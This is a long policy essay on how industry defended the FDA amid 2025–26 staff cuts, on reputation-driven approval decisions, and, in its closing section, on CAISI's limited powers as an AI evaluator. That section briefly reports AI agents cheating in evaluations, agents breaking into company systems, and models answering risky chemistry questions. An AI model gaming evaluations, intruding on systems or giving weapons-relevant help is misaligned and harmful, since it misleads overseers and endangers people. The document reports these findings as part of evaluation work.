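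Another challenge came after the 2016 election, when Donald Trump's advisers considered Jim O'Neill, an investor, to run the FDA. O'Neill had argued in 2014 that the agency should let companies sell drugs once they had shown them to be safe, and leave proof of efficacy until later. This would have undone the main achievement of the 1962 drug law. Many drug executives preferred Scott Gottlieb, a doctor and former FDA official with close ties to the industry, and in March 2017 Trump nominated him.

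Companies that had once fought the efficacy requirement now had reasons to keep it. They had paid for trials that new competitors could skip if it were dropped. Carpenter also told WNYC Studios that patients, doctors and insurers often wouldn't trust drugs released on safety alone. But nobody had to fight very hard, because Trump never formally proposed approval on safety alone, and telling a new administration which candidate you prefer takes little effort. O'Neill returned to government in 2025 as deputy health secretary.

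### The vaccine pledge of September 2020

In the summer of 2020 Trump suggested several times that a Covid vaccine might be ready by the election on 3 November. Many Americans worried that the FDA would authorise one too early to please him. On 8 September the heads of nine vaccine makers, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, promised to apply for authorisation only after their vaccines had been shown to be safe and effective in a Phase 3 trial designed to satisfy regulators such as the FDA.

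The next month the FDA published a requirement that White House officials had been holding up. A company had to follow at least half of its volunteers for two months after their last dose before applying for authorisation. Pfizer announced its first results six days after the election, and the FDA authorised its vaccine in December.

This is the clearest case of drug companies publicly defending a strict standard. The pledge could have been expensive, because a company with promising early results was giving up the chance to reach the market before its trial finished. But each of the nine companies knew that its main rivals had made the same promise, and all of them needed healthy people to accept a new vaccine. FDA staff and outside scientists were also resisting the pressure, so it's hard to tell how much difference the pledge made.

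### Mifepristone and the courts

On 7 April 2023 Matthew Kacsmaryk, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that he would suspend the FDA's 2000 approval of mifepristone, one of two drugs that American doctors use together for abortions. Albert Bourla, the head of Pfizer, and dozens of other executives signed an open letter that defended the FDA's authority and called for the ruling to be reversed (CNN (2023)). More than 500 had signed within days, including leaders of Merck, Bayer and Novartis, according to Planned Parenthood's *ICYMI* (2023). Executives from Moderna, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson had not signed when Drug Topics' *Hundreds of pharma executives sign open letter condemning mifepristone ruling* appeared.

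Most of these companies had no stake in mifepristone. They feared that if one judge could cancel a 22-year-old approval, opponents of any other drug could look for a sympathetic court too. Carpenter told WNYC Studios that a company with a poor drug might also find a judge willing to order its approval, and the market could fill up with such drugs. The letter's signers focused on the risk of canceled approvals, which threatened products they already sold.

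Drug companies and medical societies also filed briefs with the higher courts. The companies argued that they could not invest in new medicines if approvals were so insecure. The societies, including the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and the American Medical Association (AMA), defended the evidence that the drug was safe, though in 1962 the AMA had opposed the efficacy requirement.

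An appeals court left the approval in place but ruled against later FDA decisions that had made the drug easier to get. In June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the whole challenge because the doctors and groups who brought it had suffered no injury that entitled them to sue. The FDA's decisions survived, but the Court did not rule on the defenders' argument that judges should not second-guess the agency's science.

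### The device reviewers who got their jobs back

In 2025 the threat came from the FDA's own superiors. Carpenter had pointed out in 2023 that the 1938 Act formally gives the power to approve drugs to the secretary of the department above the FDA, and that only custom keeps secretaries out of the decisions. Kathleen Sebelius broke that custom in 2011, when she stopped the agency from letting girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. Carpenter warned that a future secretary who opposed vaccines could block one for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025.

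That month the administration fired FDA employees who were still on probation, usually people in their first two years of government work. Former officials estimated that about 700 lost their jobs, including more than 220 in the medical device centre, roughly a tenth of its staff (Perrone 2025, *FDA scrambles to rehire entire teams overseeing medical devices*).

AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, protested publicly within days of the firings. Its head, Scott Whitaker, argued that industry fees, not taxes, had at least partly funded many of these employees, and that firing them could therefore have legal implications (RAPS (2025)). Fees covered more than half of the device programme's $791 million budget. About a week after the firings, the FDA began calling and emailing device reviewers to rehire them, in some cases as whole teams. It aimed to rehire about 300 people in all, according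 to a Reuters report cited in Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff*.

Industry fees pay for all of the FDA's tobacco centre, so firing its staff saved taxpayers nothing, yet Perrone found no sign of an effort to bring back the 100 or so people it had lost. The food programme lost nearly 90, and its head resigned in protest. Fee funding alone didn't protect the tobacco reviewers. Tobacco companies must pay whether or not they like the service, and their fees don't buy negotiated deadlines, whereas device makers had bargained for particular reviewers and wanted them back.

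This episode is the best evidence that an industry can change what happens to an agency by defending it. It's only one case, and the administration was also reversing careless firings elsewhere in the government, where no industry had complained. Still, it's hard to explain why the device centre did so much better than the tobacco centre unless AdvaMed's defence made a difference.

### Why drug companies said so little

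PhRMA and BIO avoided criticising the February firings. Their leaders feared that Trump and Kennedy would retaliate, according to BioCentury's *Prioritizing relationship with Trump and Kennedy, BIO and PhRMA do not protest* (2025). They also wanted the White House's help in changing how Medicare negotiates drug prices and in restricting the middlemen who manage drug benefits. At an industry event, PhRMA's head, Stephen Ubl, called the FDA "the gold standard around the world" but did not clearly connect this to the firings (Citeline's *PhRMA Still All In For Trump Despite Chaos Hitting US Health Sector*).

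In late March the administration forced out Peter Marks, who ran the centre for vaccines and other biologics (medicines made from living things). BIO's head, John Crowley, warned that losing him would "erode scientific standards". KFF Health News' *Biotech Industry Wary After Top FDA Vaccine Official Forced To Resign* describes the warning as a rare intervention. On 1 April the administration began laying off about 3,500 more FDA employees. Former commissioners said the administration had crippled the agency's ability to review medical products, and a leading fund of biotechnology shares fell by nearly 4% that day (BioCentury, *FDA layoffs could cripple agency, former FDA commissioners say*, 2025). One of the former commissioners, David Kessler, told a House committee that the FDA had lost 1,000 person-years of expertise within weeks (Serebrov, *Loss of experience at US FDA raises concerns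 as impacts felt*, 2025).

PhRMA responded mildly, saying the cuts raised questions about whether the FDA could fulfil its mission. Lisa Jarvis, a Bloomberg columnist, complained that the industry had "remained on the sidelines", probably because executives expected the parts of the agency they relied on to survive (Jarvis (2025), in *Comment*).

Small biotechnology companies had more to fear from delay, since many have no product to sell and depend on investors' money. By April nearly 30% of the small and medium-sized ones listed in America had a market value no higher than the cash they held, according to Gulf Today's *Dozens of biotech firms face funding barriers* (2025). Investors were in effect valuing these companies' drugs at nothing. The FDA's troubles were only part of the reason, because biotechnology shares had been falling since 2021.

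That month more than 200 biotechnology leaders backed a letter to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chaired the committee that oversees the FDA. No Patient Left Behind, a coalition of investors, companies and patient advocates, published it as *A Letter to Senate HELP Committee Chairman Bill Cassidy*. The signers described delayed meetings and reviewers who disappeared partway through a case. One Massachusetts company's appeal against an FDA decision was suspended because its contact at the agency wasn't confident that any senior staff would be left to hear it.

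They asked the government to lift the hiring freeze, keep to review deadlines and protect the FDA's right to collect fees. The last request went against the view of Kennedy, who thought fees compromised the agency. Some signers also named eight employees they wanted the FDA to rehire, all of them involved in the user-fee programme, workload planning or the drug centre's strategy office. At least three of the eight represented the agency in February 2026, when it negotiated the next fee agreement with industry, according to its minutes (FDA, 2026). It isn't clear from the minutes how they came to be there, and the agency needed such people anyway. Still, it was unusual for companies to ask the government to rehire officials who bargained with them.

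The signers praised senior officials who had let reviewers "set aside formal guidance that, if imposed strictly, would stymie progress", so they were not asking for a stricter FDA. The companies wanted expertise at the agency partly because experts were more willing to depart from the guidance. An experienced reviewer can judge when an unusual trial is good enough, whereas a new one may insist on the written rule.

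### Four leaders and no commissioner

In November 2025 No Patient Left Behind published a survey in which 82% of the biopharmaceutical executives and regulatory specialists who replied were worried about the FDA's ability to function. Hundreds of industry leaders signed the accompanying letter, *A Letter to FDA Commissioner Marty Makary* (2025). The main complaint was that officials kept reversing what earlier officials had agreed to. Some companies had moved trials abroad. The respondents' concerns went beyond their own applications, and they also faulted the agency for not defending vaccine science.

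The signers welcomed the appointment of Richard Pazdur, who had run the agency's cancer reviews for many years, as head of the drug centre. Makary, the commissioner, had just persuaded him to take the job. Pazdur announced his departure three weeks later. Executives and former commissioners then openly questioned where the agency was heading, according to Axios' *FDA reaches "tipping point" after high-level departures* (2025).

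The same month, in the New England Journal of Medicine, twelve former commissioners criticised Marks's successor, Vinay Prasad, for proposing to demand more evidence for some vaccines. They thought this would delay useful vaccines and bypass the usual scientific debate. In 2026, rare-disease patient groups, companies and investors complained that Prasad's centre had become less flexible about trials. The FDA's defenders were now often opposing demands for more evidence.

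BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025) described the effects of the staff departures, but most of its sources asked for anonymity because they feared that speaking openly would harm their dealings with the FDA. The power to approve drugs had once made companies obey the agency. Now the people damaging the agency held that power, which discouraged companies from criticising them.

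Makary resigned under pressure in May 2026. The next day Ubl asked for a successor who would "calm the waters", and Chris Boerner, the head of Bristol Myers Squibb, said his company planned 10 to 15 years ahead and needed consistent rules (Axios' *Pharma leaders hope next FDA head calms waters* (2026)). Boerner was blunter about Trump's plan to tie American drug prices to lower prices abroad, saying it would lead to rationing. By then the large companies were willing to contradict the administration in public, at least over prices.

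More than 100 biotechnology leaders then wrote to Trump to recommend Pazdur as commissioner, according to BioSpace's *Biotech leaders pitch Pazdur as next FDA chief*. They wrote that capital disappears "when standards shift mid-process". Several companies, including Replimune and uniQure, had suffered delays after the agency suddenly reversed its guidance. In August Trump instead nominated Heidi Overton, a doctor who worked on his domestic policy staff (Jensen 2026, *Trump nominates policy aide Overton to lead FDA*).

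The White House withdrew Overton's nomination in November. Kyle Diamantas, who had led the agency since May, resigned effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper (2026), *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Kennedy replaced him with Sara Brenner, who had already served as acting commissioner in early 2025. Hers is the fourth appointment to the top job in under two years, counting her first spell. Some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner (2026), *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

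In July 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical societies went further and sued Kennedy for changing the government's advice on who should get Covid vaccines. But that advice comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so winning would not have restored anybody's job at the FDA.

### What the defenders saved

The letters and the fees did not prevent staff losses. Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* that the drug centre lost a net 1,093 employees in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and the biologics centre lost 224. Both had been growing a year earlier. Together they shrank from about 7,400 people to 6,100, or roughly 18%, slightly more than the 15% estimated for the whole agency.

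The agency has since tried to rebuild. In mid-2026 it was trying to fill about 2,200 jobs, according to PharmaVoice, and in November it still had more than 1,000 open (Bilodeau (2026), *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Elizabeth Jungman, a lawyer who used to work at the FDA, told PharmaVoice that prestige and job security once drew experts to the agency, but that hiring managers no longer saw the same kind of applicants. She also saw signs that normal procedure was returning under the acting leaders who followed Makary, and that the review divisions were regaining power over decisions.

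Robert Califf, who led the agency under Presidents Obama and Biden, writes in *Federal Service* (Califf, 2026) that the remaining staff are mostly meeting the user-fee goals and that basic decision-making is intact. But companies can no longer get as much advice from experienced staff, and the agency has too few people to inspect factories and watch for harm from products already on sale.

The FDA work that has held up is mostly work that companies pay for and can measure. Their lobbying may not explain all of this. The health department said in 2025 that its April layoffs would spare reviewers and inspectors, and the staff who stayed worked hard to meet the deadlines. But inspections have still suffered, and no industry campaigned for inspectors as AdvaMed did for device reviewers.

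The defenders did not protect the agency as a whole, and only partly protected the parts they needed. Device makers got their reviewers back, but biotechnology companies asked for experienced advisers and for Pazdur, and got neither. The large drug companies had the most influence and waited longest to use it. They have not needed to use much of it on the FDA's behalf so far, because their drugs are still getting approved at about the usual rate.

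That may make the companies too comfortable, because the FDA can meet the deadline a company paid for by sending a "complete response" letter, which refuses approval for now, even if the refusal is needless. Jungman told PharmaVoice that overworked reviewers might be sending these letters to gain time. "It is sometimes easier to get to no than to get to yes," she said. The Chamber of Commerce already complains that too many applications receive such a letter before the FDA eventually approves them.

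## How guarding a reputation shaped the FDA's decisions, and how the reputation weakened

An overworked reviewer may find it easier to reject a drug because a wrong rejection usually harms the FDA less than a wrong approval. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, and reporters and members of Congress know to blame the agency that approved it. When the FDA holds up a good drug, patients die of a disease they already had, and few of their relatives ever learn that a treatment existed.

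Henry Miller, the former FDA official, saw this in the early 1980s, when he led the team reviewing the first genetically engineered human insulin. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because if anything went wrong, the quick approval would look bad. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, an essay by critics of the agency, retells the story and adds another difference between the two errors. A bad drug on the market causes injuries, complaints and lawsuits, so somebody eventually corrects the mistake. A delay produces no such warning and can last for years.

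Companies had little hope of correcting it in court. Vincent Kleinfeld, a lawyer who had worked both for the government and in private practice, complained in 1970 that judges tended to equate the FDA "with God, motherhood, and country".

### A threshold for approval

Fear of blame can raise the standard of proof, as a simple rule shows. Suppose a drug would save B lives a year if it is good and cause H deaths a year if it is bad, and the FDA puts the chance that it is good at p. Approval helps patients on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means p must be above H/(H + B). If B is 100 and H is 200, p must be above two-thirds.

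If officials give each death caused by an approved drug three times as much weight as each death that a missing drug would have prevented, their threshold rises to 600/700, or about 86%. If the drug starts with an even chance of being good and each successful trial triples the odds, one success brings the chance to 75%. That is high enough for approval to benefit patients on average, but it is below the officials' threshold, so they wait for a second success to bring it to 90%. At 75%, approval would save a net 25 lives a year on average, and those lives are lost while the officials wait.

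A second trial may expose a bad drug, so an agency that cared only about patients might want one too. But the agency could approve the drug, let the company sell it while running the second trial, and withdraw approval if the trial failed. This doesn't always work, because patients may not volunteer for a trial when they can buy the drug.

Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* suggests why officials may dislike withdrawing a drug even when doing so would limit injuries. A withdrawal shows everyone that the approval was a mistake, so the agency doesn't get its reputation back. The agency in his model therefore treats approval as irreversible. It keeps gathering data until the benefit of approving outweighs both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

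None of this proves that the real FDA is too strict. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the best limit on a useless drug's chance of passing its trials, which is normally 2.5%, for 25 deadly diseases. They used data on how severe each disease is to weigh the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects against the harm of rejecting an effective one. The best limit for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, because patients with no other treatment have little to lose by trying a drug that fails. It was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver but only 1.2% for prostate cancer, for which the usual standard was too lenient.

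These results weigh more against using one standard for every disease than against caution in general. FDA guidance has since dropped the fixed limit for some trials that formally combine new results with earlier evidence.

### Peltzman and the drug lag

In 1973 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, estimated the harm done by the 1962 amendments. He counted an average of 42 drugs a year with new active ingredients between 1951 and 1962, and 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He blamed the amendments for much of the fall. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*, he also found in a 1974 book that the amendments had delayed drugs by two years or more.

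*The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) describes how Peltzman estimated the 1962 drug law's costs and benefits to consumers. He compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later. If exaggerated claims had led doctors to prescribe useless drugs, demand should have dropped as they found out. It hardly did, even before 1962, so Peltzman concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. He estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. But they lost $300 million to $400 million a year because they had fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million because of weaker competition. He put the net cost at $250 million to $350 million a year.

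The argument's weakest step is the assumption that doctors find out whether a treatment works. Seidman notes that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments, and both Panalba's popularity and Grennan and Town's findings on stents support this. Steady demand may therefore only mean that doctors were still fooled.

The count of new drugs is hard to interpret too. Some of the missing drugs were presumably worthless, and economists proposed several other reasons for the slowdown. The $100 million also leaves out the protection of people in trials. Kelsey had refused to approve thalidomide, but doctors had already received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and given them to about 20,000 American patients. According to Seidman, ten babies were born with deformities as a result. Peltzman did try to weigh such disasters against delays to major new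 treatments, but his calculation was highly speculative.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971, without putting a dollar value on the difference. He found the United States well behind. This drug lag mattered most for useful drugs, such as those for high blood pressure. New ones kept appearing in Britain between 1963 and 1973, while Americans got none of them. Louis Lasagna had helped Kefauver, but he joined Wardell in arguing that individual doctors should ultimately weigh a drug's risks for their own patients. The AMA had once made much the same argument.

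The lag in approvals has since disappeared. The former FDA employee writing in Asterisk says the agency has been the world's fastest drug reviewer in recent years. It approved 61 new drugs in 2024 and nearly as many in 2025, according to Citeline's *US FDA Inconsistency?*. Critics still complain that the agency is too cautious. In *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), the Taxpayers Protection Alliance accuses it of rejecting drugs for minor manufacturing problems or for relying on trials from a single region.

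Fast reviews also remove only part of the loss that Peltzman was trying to measure. Companies still spend years on trials before they apply, and review times don't reflect the drugs they never develop because trials are too expensive. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Miller pointed to longer trials, more patients per application and sharply rising development costs as signs that the FDA had become more cautious over two decades. Delay can still do great harm when a product is valuable enough. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that faster approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits.

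### Patients who made delay visible

People with AIDS did more to change the FDA in the 1980s than economists' estimates did. They knew they were dying, knew which experimental drugs they wanted, and were organised. Protesters swamped the FDA's headquarters while it was reviewing ddI, an early AIDS drug, and the agency approved the drug quickly. Cancer patients pressed for faster access too. The people harmed by delay were now identifiable, as the people harmed by bad drugs had always been.

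The FDA began letting patients with no alternatives take unapproved drugs under "compassionate use". It also required fewer trials for some drugs and accepted surrogate endpoints, which are early signs, such as a laboratory measurement, that should predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. According to Asterisk, Carpenter argues that the protests worked because they attacked the agency's moral reputation. He sees the reforms as a skilful response that preserved the agency's power, though many histories describe them as a surrender.

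When AIDS patients protested the price of AZT, another early treatment, they targeted its maker, Burroughs Wellcome, rather than the FDA. They chained themselves to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, and the company then cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400. Carpenter takes this as evidence that patients blame the FDA when they have no drug and the company when the drug is expensive.

### Favourable treatment without capture

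*Protection without Capture* makes that observation central to its model, in which patients who have a drug that works for them stop pressing for others. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures half of them. A second drug that cures 60% would help only 30,000 of the 50,000 still sick, so the agency faces less pressure to approve it, although it is the better drug. The model multiplies the number of patients by a measure of how well organised they and their supporters are, and also allows for drugs still in development. Larger companies tend to enter new markets first, so they benefit from the pressure more often.

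They also benefit from familiarity, because reviewers who know a drug's maker start with less uncertainty and have less to learn by waiting. A familiar company with a somewhat poor safety record can even get approval faster than an unknown one with identical trial results.

Real approvals show a similar pattern. The economist Mary Olson found that between 1990 and 1992 the FDA approved drugs faster for companies with more employees and more applications. An agency that wants only to protect its reputation and satisfy patients could produce these findings. They would also look like evidence of capture to scholars who followed the advice of George Stigler, a founder of capture theory, and inferred a regulation's true purpose from who gains by it.

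The model does not show that the FDA is independent, either, because a captured agency would also favour these companies. Carpenter proposes ways to distinguish the two explanations. If large companies do no better than small ones that have submitted the same number of applications, familiarity is the likelier explanation. If patient pressure gives the first drug for a disease its advantage, that advantage should be greater where patients are better organised.

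Familiarity helps a company only if reviewers remember it. Carpenter suggests that when many staff leave, large companies may lose less than small ones because new staff already know the large companies' names. If he is right, the staff losses of 2025 and 2026 would have hurt small biotechnology companies both by slowing reviews and by removing the people who knew them.

### Deadlines and safety warnings

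The deadlines that came with user fees made slowness a visible failure for the FDA. Everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, but the harm from a hurried decision may take years to appear.

In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had a 14% chance of later leaving the market or receiving a "black box" warning, the most serious kind, compared with 3% for other drugs. FDA officials replied that they could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. One of them, Douglas Throckmorton, pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

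Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those are only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassifications could change the result considerably. Reviewers may also take longest over the drugs that worry them most, in which case late approval would be a sign of danger rather than its cause.

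*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with data from a longer period. It found that decisions piled up just before deadlines and that these approvals led to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from advisory committees suggested that staff were rushing the last stage of the review, when they settle the label and plan how to manage a drug's risks. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis ignored obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected for both, the link between deadline approvals and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both sides had a position to defend.

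The evidence is too disputed to show that deadlines made drugs more dangerous. Deadlines also got good drugs to patients sooner, and Carpenter and his colleagues accept that this benefit could outweigh any harm.

### Vioxx and later controversies

Asterisk reports that the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006. The biggest scandal of those years came in 2004, when it became clear that the agency had failed to act quickly on growing evidence that Vioxx, a popular painkiller, caused heart attacks and strokes. Carpenter's model assumes that an agency can't undo an approval's effect on its reputation. If that is right, officials have less reason to look hard for faults in a drug they have already approved. After years of criticism that the FDA approved drugs too slowly, complaints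 shifted to its approving them too fast.

Other controversies followed. Critics blamed the agency for approving the opioid OxyContin and for responding slowly as addiction spread. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, overruled her staff to approve Exondys for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, on limited evidence of benefit. In 2021 the agency approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced plaques in the brain, without clear evidence that patients had improved. Sachs, Price and Zettler (2024) call the decision highly controversial, and Ramachandran (2022) told a House committee that the approval had exposed other longstanding problems at the FDA.

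Patients with either disease had advocates and few other treatments, so Carpenter's model would predict strong pressure on the FDA to approve drugs for them. The FDA could therefore be too lenient with some drugs and too strict with others, depending on who was watching each decision.

The FDA made mistakes over tests early in the Covid pandemic, but then authorised effective vaccines in record time. Its reputation later had one of its sharpest falls, as opinion about the vaccines split along political lines.

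### Its own errors or a general loss of trust?

The New York Times has blamed the FDA's present weakness partly on the agency's own missteps over the years. The Asterisk essay instead describes the agency as one victim of a collapse of trust in institutions across American society. The fall from 61% to 36% fits the first explanation quite well, because it happened around the time of Vioxx. But two polls can't show when the fall began, or whether Americans were losing faith in other institutions equally fast. The years after 2020 fit the second explanation better, because the vaccines should have improved the agency's reputation if performance were all that mattered.

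Both explanations could be true, since an agency that people already associated with Vioxx and OxyContin would have had more trouble defending a new vaccine. Carpenter traces much of the decline to a rightward shift in politics since the 1990s. Miller replies in Issues in Science and Technology that Congress gave the FDA more power after that shift began, including the authority to demand new trials once a drug is on sale. He thinks the agency lost respect by becoming too cautious and difficult for industry. But different audiences had different complaints, and his account may explain why companies were unhappy but not why the public turned against the FDA after Vioxx.

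A falling reputation doesn't prove that the FDA's decisions got worse. In *Regulator Status*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that the agency's reputation came from its scientific prestige, not from balancing the costs and benefits of regulation well. The Asterisk author, who joined the FDA in 2008, thought the agency was far better by the time they left than it had been in the 1970s, when its reputation was at its height.

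## What standing government AI evaluators have in 2026

The FDA can lose much of the public's respect and still decide which drugs go on sale, because the 1938 Act gives it that power. No law gives CAISI, the US government's AI evaluator, similar power over AI models. It tests American companies' unreleased models only if the companies choose to share them, and a company can release a model whatever CAISI finds.

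### Three names in three years

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) started as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses it, said the safety institute's job was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that it would become CAISI. NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems.

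In September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre was soon renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though it did most of its published work under its earlier names.

The centre has had as much trouble keeping a leader as the FDA has. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, and other staff have left.

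Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The FDA collects nearly that much in fees from two drug applications.

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget. Like CAISI, it has no veto and relies on companies to give it early access to their models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. But unlike a new drug, which needs FDA approval before it can be sold in the United States, a model can go on sale in Europe without approval, and the Commission has to step in to stop it.

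### What CAISI has tested

The institute signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. NIST lists a pre-release model test that the institute ran jointly with its British counterpart. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). By then the government had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI plan, according to ExecutiveGov. A new administration can therefore change the terms on which CAISI gets access to models, whereas it would need Congress to release drug companies from their duty to apply to the FDA.

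According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mandate covers unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also covers the abilities and security flaws of foreign models. The centre is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

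CAISI's best-known assessments since 2025 have been of Chinese models. It evaluated several DeepSeek models, then DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and later GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI didn't need permission to test them. An American company that dislikes a published finding could refuse to share its next model. That gives CAISI a reason to be more careful about what it publishes on American models, though there is no public evidence that it has softened a finding.

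During the summer the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST has since released the centre's guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. It is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. ABC News therefore goes too far when it describes the centre as having stopped publishing its research altogether.

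Outside partners do some of the centre's work. On 28 October Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership with the centre that began in February 2025 (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The government chose the subject, experts wrote the questions, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models typically got about half right, and the best got about 67%.

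Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried a high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that companies can't train their models on them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of government relations, said that analysing the results and making policy was the government's job. The FDA of the 1960s also borrowed experts it couldn't afford to hire, but it could act on their verdicts by taking drugs off the market.

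### The June order and the secret framework

The administration nearly asked for more. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reports that before May 2026 some officials publicly compared their plan for overseeing frontier models to an "FDA for AI". Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft would have let companies give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its release to other trusted partners. The order he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days.

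The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattack and defence, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they were to set up a voluntary framework under which a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model next. Those partners get access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies.

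The 30 days are a maximum and end when the model is released to those partners, not to the public. The order gives nobody the power to put a release on hold, whereas the FDA can do so with a drug's first human trial. The order also rules out using the framework to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

CAISI has a small role under the order. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and they consult NIST along with several White House officials. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, and the order does not include the head of NIST among the officials he should consult. The threshold also concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking would fall below it even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI could still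 test that model for biological risks if the company agreed.

A White House official said the framework was finished by its August deadline, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems (The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Forlini (2026) reported that several large technology companies went to Washington on 4 August to review the framework, and that the White House had no plans to show it to anyone else. According to Fortune (2026), much of the industry doesn't know which models it covers, where the thresholds are or who the trusted partners will be. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). CBS News reported the next day that it was still unpublished.

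Later that month the White House announced an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not explained how it would check whether they kept their promises. He also created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

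The government can keep a model from customers without a licensing law. Export controls took Anthropic's Fable model off the market for a time, though a newer version, Fable 5.2, was generally released in November. CAISI's published mandate doesn't let it impose or lift such controls. CAISI does much of the unclassified testing, the NSA decides which models count as dangerously good at hacking, and other officials hold the few powers that can stop a sale. In most cases, the company alone decides when to release a model.

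### CAISI's reputation on Carpenter's four sides

CAISI's performance is unproven. It can't block a model as Kelsey blocked thalidomide, so it can at most give a warning that later proves correct. If it has given a company such a warning in private, the public doesn't know.

Its technical reputation is the best of the four. Its staff have published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, a problem that anyone who tests models has to understand. Several of the leading American developers have agreed to let the centre test their models, Britain's much richer institute works with it, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. This suggests that people who can judge its work respect it, although companies have other reasons for wanting a government tester. The departures threaten this reputation, because a centre this small could lose most of its expertise in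 one field when a few people leave.

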